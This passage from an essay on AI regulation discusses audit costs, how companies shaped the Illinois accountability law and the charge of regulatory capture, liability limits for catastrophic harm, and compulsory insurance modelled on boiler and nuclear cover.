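Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies than for their smaller rivals. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company that has just reached the Illinois threshold, but 0.01 percent of the revenue of one with $50 billion. Safety rules can entrench large firms this way. Exempting small companies helps, but a well-funded start-up with no revenue could then train a dangerous model without having to be audited. A threshold based on the model's abilities would close this gap, if regulators could measure them reliably. A California Legislature analysis estimated that a 2025 version of the auditor registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, some of which auditors' fees would cover.

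Each outsider who sees a model's inner workings adds to the risk of a leak, but companies already show secrets to accountants, security testers and possible buyers under strict terms. The more sensitive the material, the stronger the case for having a small team read it on the company's premises and letting a second team read it there later.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that a leading company would write rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Anthropic does try to influence the law. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the company supported the Illinois bill, and that later amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications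 and protecting proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the law by a year and ruled out private lawsuits under it.

These changes made the law easier for the companies it covers, and the software industry also welcomed the removal of California's commission. So the companies' influence seems to have weakened the rules more than it created barriers to competitors. That is also a form of capture, and abandoning the rules wouldn't fix it. It would help more if the people who write the standards and appoint the auditors didn't depend on the companies for money or future jobs. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This gives the groups more knowledge and may stop one company from dominating, but the companies might all want low standards.

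### Liability and insurance

The law can make companies pay for the harm their products do, instead of requiring checks beforehand. Companies then have a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and the government doesn't have to decide in advance what is safe. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents that an auditor might never see. The SAFE AI draft would extend liability to harm that developers didn't intend their models to do. Nobody can sue under the new Illinois Act, but it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place.

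Liability works poorly for the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society should pay $200 million to remove the risk. But if the company could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss is only $50 million, so it saves money by leaving the risk in place. Victims also have to prove which model harmed them, which may be hard after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

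Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to check AI companies. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has insured boilers since 1866 and sends engineers to inspect them because it pays if they explode. It could learn from many explosions which boilers were dangerous, but insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly and to require AI companies that sell to the government to carry explicit cover. An insurer might then demand an audit, and would have more reason than the company to want an honest one.

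American nuclear power combines these methods. Operators must buy private insurance and promise to share the cost of an accident at any plant, which together provide about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount because no insurer would cover the worst case. The government still licenses every reactor before it starts.
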